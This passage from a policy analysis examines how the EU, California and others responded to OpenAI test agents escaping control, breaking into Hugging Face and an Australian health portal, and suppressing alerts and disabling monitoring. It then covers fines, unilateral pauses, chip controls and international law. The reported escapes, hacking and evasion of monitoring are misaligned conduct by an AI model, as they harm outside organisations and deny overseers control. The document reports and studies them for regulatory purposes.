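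At first the Commission named no recipients. In October the Swiss news agency AWP reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggested that some of the industry's talk of human extinction might be marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That position is reasonable for someone enforcing a product-safety law, but it doesn't address a dangerous model that the company keeps for itself.

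On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, this time about the escapes. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that her officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. They also asked which models were involved. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission a full picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

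Virkkunen described reporting escapes during testing as an obligation, and said that both companies had complied. In the dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers such escapes, this gives the Commission's broader reading of the Act some support in practice. The support is limited because a cautious company may file a report without conceding that it has to, and no court has considered the point.

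Her remark about the press is more worrying for enforcement. The Act relies on companies to report serious incidents, and a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. The AI Office also has a whistleblower channel, which Mätzler mentions only in passing. That channel may be more useful than the formal questions, since an engineer could use it during a run. Virkkunen said requests for information are always the first step and investigations could follow.

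### California's investigation and lawsuit

American states began by sending letters. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that in August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the break-in.

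In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog over the AI industry, published an analysis alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the argument. In May OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, in which it committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the Midas Project considers each release a violation.

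OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control. On the facts Forlini gives, the accusation looks fairly strong, although OpenAI could argue that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. California hasn't said publicly whether it thinks OpenAI complied.

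California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed to the public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI itself, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Still, an ordinary investigation produced information about unreleased models that the public hadn't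 received under any AI law. The state says OpenAI otherwise provided little in response to its subpoenas beyond blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains California's two legal claims. One is that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing are a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes the air. The state argues that the potential harm to everyone who depends on connected computers outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

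This claim avoids both gaps that kept the newer laws from covering the break-in. It doesn't depend on whether OpenAI ever sells the model, and it doesn't require deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Its weakness is that the known victims so far are particular organisations, while the harm to the wider public is mostly a risk. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future hacking is too speculative to count as a nuisance, and a judge may be reluctant to apply an old doctrine to a new industry when the legislature has recently passed a statute for that industry.

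The other claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. If the documents support this allegation, this is probably the easier claim to prove, because courts are used to comparing a company's promises with its conduct. But a developer that had promised nothing would be less exposed to such a claim, so companies could respond by saying less about safety.

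The caption of the state's complaint cites only these two laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a plaintiff can argue that breaking another statute is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. That argument would be awkward for the break-in, since California has already said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but it would fit the missing risk tiers better.

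Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, and any profits the court traces to the misconduct.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but so far he has sued only OpenAI. OpenAI also denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the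 attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one in July, according to Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. In response, the state points to the Australian health portal.

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This is the nearest anyone has come to asking an American court to stop frontier training. Unlike Bonta, the groups are private parties, so they can use this law only if the practice has cost them money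 or property.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Bonta's case is also at an early stage. On 22 November he was still telling his newsletter readers why he had filed it, and there were no reports of a court ruling on either claim.

### Would a fine deter anyone?

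A fine deters a company that weighs only money if

$$p \times F > G$$

where $p$ is the probability that an authority catches the violation and imposes the fine, $F$ is the size of the fine, and $G$ is what the company gains by violating the rule. Forlini gives SB 53's maximum as $1 million per violation, scaled by severity. The AI Act's maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

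Comparing them requires OpenAI's revenue, which is uncertain. Sherwood News reported that the company's chief financial officer put annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025. This is a yearly rate projected from a shorter period, so turnover for the whole year was probably lower. In September 2026 Axios reported a rate near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The AI Act bases its fines on turnover in the preceding financial year, so the $20 billion figure is the better guide to a fine imposed in 2026.

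If OpenAI's annual revenue is $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation. OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. If California counted each of the four missing risk tiers for each of the three releases as a separate violation, its maximum penalty would rise to $12 million, a little over five hours' revenue.

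Whether these sums deter violations depends on what the rule requires. A company that already tests its models gains little by failing to publish a risk tier, since publishing takes little extra work, and anyone can see when the tier is missing. Even $1 million might be enough to deter that violation if companies expected the attorney general to collect it.

Fines are less likely to deter a company from breaking a rule that requires it to pause a run. Suppose a month's pause would delay a model that earns $1 billion a month. Ignoring the rule then gains the company about $1 billion. If it has a one in five chance of being caught and fined, the expected European fine is $120 million, which is less than the model earns in four days. The expected fine under SB 53 is $200,000, or about nine minutes of earnings. Even if the company were certain to pay a $600 million European fine, it would still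 gain by ignoring the rule. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum European fine rises to $2.1 billion, which would start to deter once the chance of paying it approached one half. So the European fine could deter companies as they grow, but only if the gain from a violation didn't grow too, and it probably would.

The penalties in Bonta's lawsuit are harder to predict. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But the state also accuses the defendants of misleading the public, and California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication in a consumer case as a separate violation. A million of those would come to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Recovering profits could add more, though it would be hard to work out what OpenAI earned from testing a model carelessly.

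Besides paying a fine, a company found to have deceived the public could lose customers, and investors and insurers would take notice. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. If Europe accounted for a fifth of a company's revenue, losing that market for three months would cost it 5 per cent of a year's turnover, which is more than the maximum fine.

None of this helps much with the most extreme risks. The advocacy groups quote Anthropic's warning, in a filing for its share offering in November, that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. No fine or award of damages can take more from a company than it has. A developer therefore has too little financial reason to prevent an unlikely disaster if the damage would far exceed the company's worth, however high the legislature sets the maximum penalty.

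### Why an order to stop could matter more

A company that expects a fine can treat it as a cost and carry on. An order to stop instead reduces $G$, on the other side of the inequality, because an unfinished run produces no model to sell. The court doesn't need to estimate the model's value, which only the developer knows with any confidence, and the developer's optimism about its own safety makes no difference. Large companies seldom defy court orders openly, partly because judges can jail individuals for contempt.

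A judge could also halt specified work until the case was decided, if the state asked for a preliminary injunction and showed that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping the work. But someone would first have to know about the run, and the judge would want evidence that this particular run was dangerous. The state usually prepares such a request through months of investigation.

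Bonta seeks something closer to a condition on training than a ban. An order to test models only in secure, monitored environments could still stop a run in practice if the company had no environment that met the standard. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees two possible benefits in the lawsuit. The judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. The case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could keep that account from becoming public.

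Supervising such an order would be difficult. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites against the company OpenAI's own October finding that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company could install every safeguard the judge required and still fail to notice that its agents had disabled them. The court would probably need an independent technical expert with continuing access to the company's systems. Without one, the judge would have to rely on OpenAI's own reports.

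### How long authorities took, and how many people they would need

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company admitted responsibility ten days later. Official action took much longer. For comparison, 100,000 H100 chips can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 53, in about 29 days.

| Official step | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | Runs of 10^26 FLOP possible in that time |
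|---|---|---|---|
| First EU requests for information | 24 or 29 August | 44 or 49 | 1.5 or 1.7 |
| California's subpoena | About 30 September | 81 | 2.8 |
| Further EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 November | 118 | 4.1 |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | 128 | 4.4 |

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same chips could have completed about 15 runs before the AI Office asked its first question.

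The comparison is somewhat unfair to the authorities because they were investigating something that had already happened. A regulator with the power to halt a run might move faster in an emergency. The largest runs also probably use well over 10^26 FLOP and may last for months, which would leave more time to intervene. But an RL phase can be much shorter than the whole project, and the September escape took minutes.

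In the Australian case, more of the delay came from the company. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the health portal on 18 June, and another 30 to tell the Australian government. California included the episode in its complaint 151 days after the agent's entry. Faster officials would have saved some of the last 67 days. To shorten the first 54, an authority would need a way to monitor agents itself or to make companies monitor them properly.

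More staff would help, and an authority might not need many. METR's investigation of the July attack took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 working days in total. Investigating 80 incidents as thoroughly would take 1,440 working days, which is about six and a half years of one person's work. At $500,000 per investigator per year, including overheads, that would cost a little over $3 million, about half of one per cent of the largest fine the Commission could impose on a company with $20 billion in turnover. The advocacy groups cite reports that companies are examining thousands of possible incidents. Every thousand would take one person about 82 years, so an authority would have to automate most of the review or choose a sample.

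That estimate assumes that the investigators understand the systems and the company gives them access. METR had OpenAI's agreement but still didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. California used subpoenas but complains that it received mostly public material. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, which is a start, but one adviser can't examine 30 companies' models.

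Authorities may also lack basic technical understanding. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, but the company was testing it internally. Most of these laws treat the difference between internal testing and release as decisive.

An authority also has to be willing to use its staff against companies that its government depends on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report estimating that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus of several billion dollars. Half of the venture capital was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

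## What does a country achieve by restraining its own developers?

Even if a government perfectly enforced a ban on dangerous training runs at home, its citizens would be exposed to runs elsewhere. Australia had no say over the OpenAI agent that got into its health portal in June 2026, and a more dangerous agent could cross borders just as easily. The ban can lose its effect if developers move the work to another country or if foreign rivals who never stopped catch up.

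How much a ban achieves also depends on which country passes it. Most of the leading developers are American, so even a perfect law in Britain or Germany would stop few of the worrying runs. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, makes the stronger claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic rules. The group thinks Washington could require American companies to slow down "today with essentially no further preparation". Restraint by the United States therefore deserves the closest examination.

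### Moving the work abroad

A developer can relocate a training run without relocating its staff, because engineers can operate a data centre from another continent. American rules have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy at home since 2022, so some of them rent chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Singapore company Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* relays a New York Times report that another data centre, due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, is expected to serve a Chinese tech giant. An American company that faced a ban at home could also try renting chips abroad.

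A legislature can partly prevent developers from avoiding a ban by moving abroad if it applies the ban to companies, wherever their data centres are. A ban on large runs by any company with an American parent would cover its data centres in Malaysia too. It wouldn't apply to engineers who resigned and joined a foreign company, but they would need chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. No other country has quite that advantage. A European country that banned large runs would have little power over a developer that left for Texas, so relocation is probably a smaller problem for the United States than for other countries.

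### How fast a rival catches up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the second leak in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The paper is mainly about whether two rivals could sustain a mutual pause, but it begins with a leading country that restrains itself alone. In the model, capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

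The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it absorbs knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. He assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. If research speeds are constant,

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

where $a$ is the follower's own research, $G$ is the gap in capability, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month.

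Say the gap is six units and the follower gains one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. At that speed it would reach the leader's present position in six months, so the leader's raw lead is six months. Now the leader halts. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to absorb. By the time the gap is three units, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month. After six months the follower still has nearly two units to go, and these take it another six months. The general formula for the catch-up time is

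$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader halts. Here it gives about 12 months, twice the raw lead. A follower that gained its one unit a month entirely from its own research would need only six.

These numbers are close to Gan's. In his full model, research accelerates as AI improves. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

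The leader can also slow down without halting, and it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Gan estimates that the follower's research moves at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Extra computation has diminishing returns in the model, so the leader could cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 per cent to just under 1 per cent and stay ahead. At half a per cent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down shrinks its lead and leaves less time for a full halt later.

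### Why some domestic rules make things worse

The leader's gain from the 12 months depends on how it uses them and on what the follower does afterwards. Gan simulates several rules for the leader while the follower races at full speed. Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI in either country.

| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if both countries run to completion |
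|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Fixed shares of computing power throughout: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe | 97% | 99% |
| AI research may use only models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

A pause looks very effective in the first column and nearly useless in the second. The first column assumes that whoever finishes first can neutralise the other country's programme, for example by some defensive intervention. Gan says he assumes this and doesn't derive it. A government that doubts the assumption should want to share its safety research, because if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause lowers the figure in the second column from 94 per cent to 47 per cent.

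The last two rules reduce the leader's own risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent when it has no rival, but they raise the total risk when it has one, because they slow the leader at the wrong time. A limit on monthly risk hardly affects weak models but severely slows strong ones, so the leader spends a long time at the most dangerous levels of capability. The follower catches up there, and there are then two very dangerous programmes. The follower's contribution to the chance of catastrophe rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, including the early months when models are less dangerous.

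This is awkward for lawmakers, because a careful regulator would write something like a rule that tightens as the danger grows. Gan doesn't claim that his ranking holds everywhere, and the follower in his model never reacts to the leader. A real one might slow down after a scare, or speed up if it saw a chance to win. Still, a country acting alone should probably take most of its delay early, while its rival is some way from the dangerous range.

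### What the model assumes, and what anyone has measured

Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and describes them as judgments in a worked example, so the model can't be cited as evidence that catching up takes a year. The 81 per cent is the amount of diffusion required in the model for both figures to be true. In the simpler version with constant speeds, if catching up takes 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, while a lead of eight months implies 58 per cent. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The 75 per cent risk without a rival also comes from the AI Futures Project.

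The six-month lag looks about right. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *America First*, written after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, also puts Chinese labs only months behind. Both compare released models, so the gap between the two countries' in-house models could be larger or smaller.

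But a government can't tell from the lag alone how long it could safely pause. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it relies mostly on diffusion and six if it relies on its own research. If it also has as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. A benchmark would show a six-month lag in every case. A government would need to know how much of each Chinese model depends on American ones, and *America First* lists this among the measurements it would be good to have. The share may be large, since Chinese labs appear to train on the outputs of American models. But the essay also credits them with several techniques that American labs now use, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers incredibly inventive, even with far less computing power.

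### The case for acting alone

If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, slowing the Americans slows everyone, and no treaty is needed. *America First* makes this argument but calls it speculation. Gan's model supports a weaker version, in which the follower slows considerably but never stops. In the example above, its speed falls from one unit a month to 0.2 as it reaches the halted leader. *America First* adds that American companies could preserve their lead by delaying only their releases and continuing development internally. That would not address runs that are dangerous before release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

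Advocates of acting alone also want to use the country's lead to work on safety. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to control AI are short of time more than chips, energy or money. There is a little evidence on how well a developer uses extra time. The few weeks OpenAI spent on its procedures in August 2026 helped it detect an escape much faster, but left an obvious fault in how it stopped the run. Nobody knows whether another 12 months would solve the harder problem of an agent that hides what it is doing.

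A large market gives a law some reach abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both filed incident reports with the European Commission under the EU's AI Act. It is harder to tell how well the law works on Chinese developers, because the Commission hasn't named most of the companies it has questioned. The law's reach also depends on how much a company wants to sell in Europe. The threat of losing those sales might persuade a company to assess risks more carefully. But a developer that expects to gain a decisive advantage from its AI could accept that loss, and the threat wouldn't affect a military programme with no European customers.

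A country that restrains its own developers may also encourage others to do the same. This has happened among American states, where New York and Illinois adopted California's approach. The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. According to the Carnegie Endowment, over four years China built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. The United States didn't respond with a binding federal law. This is weak evidence, because Beijing wrote those rules for its own reasons and mostly applied them to public services. Neither country has tested the idea properly by visibly halting its largest training runs to see how the other responds. Gan doubts that such a halt would work without an agreement. In his game-theoretic model, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, unless monitoring makes a secret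 advance unattractive.

### Controlling chips instead

A country that doubts that its rivals will follow its example can try to slow them down. Chip export controls are the main way for a country to do this on its own, and they are the only American rules that directly affect how much training a foreign developer can do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to send goods on its control list to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. It added advanced AI chips to the list in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. BIS also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, which is how it controls the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. In December 2024 it extended that authority to more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls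 on advanced computing* (2024) explains. A controlled chip stays controlled after somebody builds it into a foreign server. BIS can also put individual companies on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell them advanced chips and other restricted technology.

In Gan's model, hardware restrictions like these slow the follower's own research. Slowing it by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time, but because computation has diminishing returns, this requires depriving the follower's researchers of about 44 per cent of their computing power. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so American labs may achieve at least as much by protecting their methods and stopping rivals from copying their models. Neither gain is large compared with the effort, although a month or two could matter if a government had a specific use for the extra time.

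Chip controls also don't distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones. They limit how much a Chinese company can compute, whatever it trains, and they don't restrict what an American company can train.

### Smuggling and rented chips

The Megaspeed case gives a fair idea of how slowly the government enforces these controls. US officials began investigating the company in 2024 and suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of customers it would not sell to, and American agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean police. BIS didn't add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later, together with six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)). These were the first additions to the list since October 2025 (Faisal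 (2026), *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

The delay may have been deliberate. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary publicly said the Commerce Department had acted late. President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government had found the suspected leak but put good relations with China ahead of closing it.

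The Commerce and Justice departments say that under Trump they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Their statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, enough for one developer to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly three months. Smugglers probably supply many buyers, most of whom could never train a frontier model, but these quantities are large enough to matter. Even blacklisted universities have obtained Nvidia chips, according to Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

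Until November 2026, Chinese developers often had no need to smuggle chips. The controls covered shipments, so a company could rent the same chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close this gap, and on 16 November BIS released a rule to do so. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another restricted country. Data centres that share work count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until roughly mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

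The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. So the limit is low enough to prevent a Chinese company from pretraining a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. But in a month the same chips could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which might be enough for a modest round of RL on a model someone else has pretrained.

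The rule depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a sensible provision under which the law presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide the information. A customer that lies through a chain of shell companies is harder to deal with. BIS also has to enforce a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before. China's commerce ministry responded to the restrictions within days by promising countermeasures.

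### The H200 licences

The United States has meanwhile both loosened and tightened its policy on selling chips to China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, one of its most powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and eligible chips passing through the country were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

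The government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy Nvidia chips. Its checks on buyers appear to have been poor. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose registered address was an empty building. Corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to a private equity firm already under American restrictions.

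Few chips arrived at first. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received their first deliveries in August, though most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

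By then about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's sales had included all of them, each would have sold for $4,000, far less than an H200 costs, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales at another time or the count is too high. But even a fraction of that number would matter, because 10,000 H200s, about as many as several large Chinese companies had each obtained, could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. All 600,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

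China's own policy kept those chips out of Chinese data centres. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and James writes that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. The more of its training China can do on its own chips, the less the United States can slow it down by withholding American ones.

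## What do existing treaties and international law require of states that host AI training?

If chip controls stop working, limits on training in the United States and China will depend more on the two countries' legal obligations to each other, which are currently minimal. Only one binding treaty deals specifically with AI, and it isn't in force. Older rules of international law arguably require a government to prevent a catastrophe that starts on its territory, but no international court has applied them to AI, and the United States and China can block most of the bodies that might do so.

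### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped draft it.

The Convention requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, they must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to these, and where appropriate require tests before a system is first used. The Convention contains no compute threshold, and it doesn't require governments to license training runs or tell anyone about them. Article 16(4) comes closest to setting a limit. It requires each party to "assess the need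 for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. Article 16(4) also applies only to uses of AI, so it doesn't cover a training run that is dangerous before anyone uses the model.

The Convention's requirements are loosest for private companies, which do most frontier training. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the Convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Its ratification therefore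 added little or nothing to what European law already required during training. Like the Act, the Convention may not cover a model that its developer keeps for itself.

Article 3 of the Convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, but unlike the AI Act, it withdraws the exemption if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test from which an agent could escape into a hospital's records would arguably meet that condition before the agent did any damage. On paper, the Convention therefore covers more testing than the AI Act does. But governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. A government that wanted to shield a frontier training run could probably describe it as national security or defence work.

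Parties must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to the Conference of the Parties on what they have done. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and can't impose penalties.

The Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't bind anyone yet. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government register, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't one. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if the four missing ratifications had come in December 2026, it would have taken effect in April 2027. The United States signed in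 September 2024 but hasn't ratified, and China hasn't signed. A state that has only signed a treaty has little obligation beyond not defeating its purpose.

### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

Customary international law may be more useful, because it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

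Judges and arbitrators have applied much the same idea to pollution, where lawyers call it the no-harm rule. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ confirmed that customary law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the environment. According to a University of Auckland commentary, this duty will bind the United States even after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

The rule requires a state to take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, but not to guarantee a result. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson 2023) lists the factors that determine how much care a state must take, including what it knows about the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the likelihood and severity of the harm. By most of these measures, the United States should owe more care over AI training than any other country. This duty extends to training by private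 companies such as OpenAI, because a government is responsible for its own failure to supervise them.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this reasoning to human extinction. It begins with the precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence. In an advisory opinion on states that sponsor seabed mining companies, it held that those states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The paper argues that so many leading researchers now fear AI that the threat meets this sort of standard.

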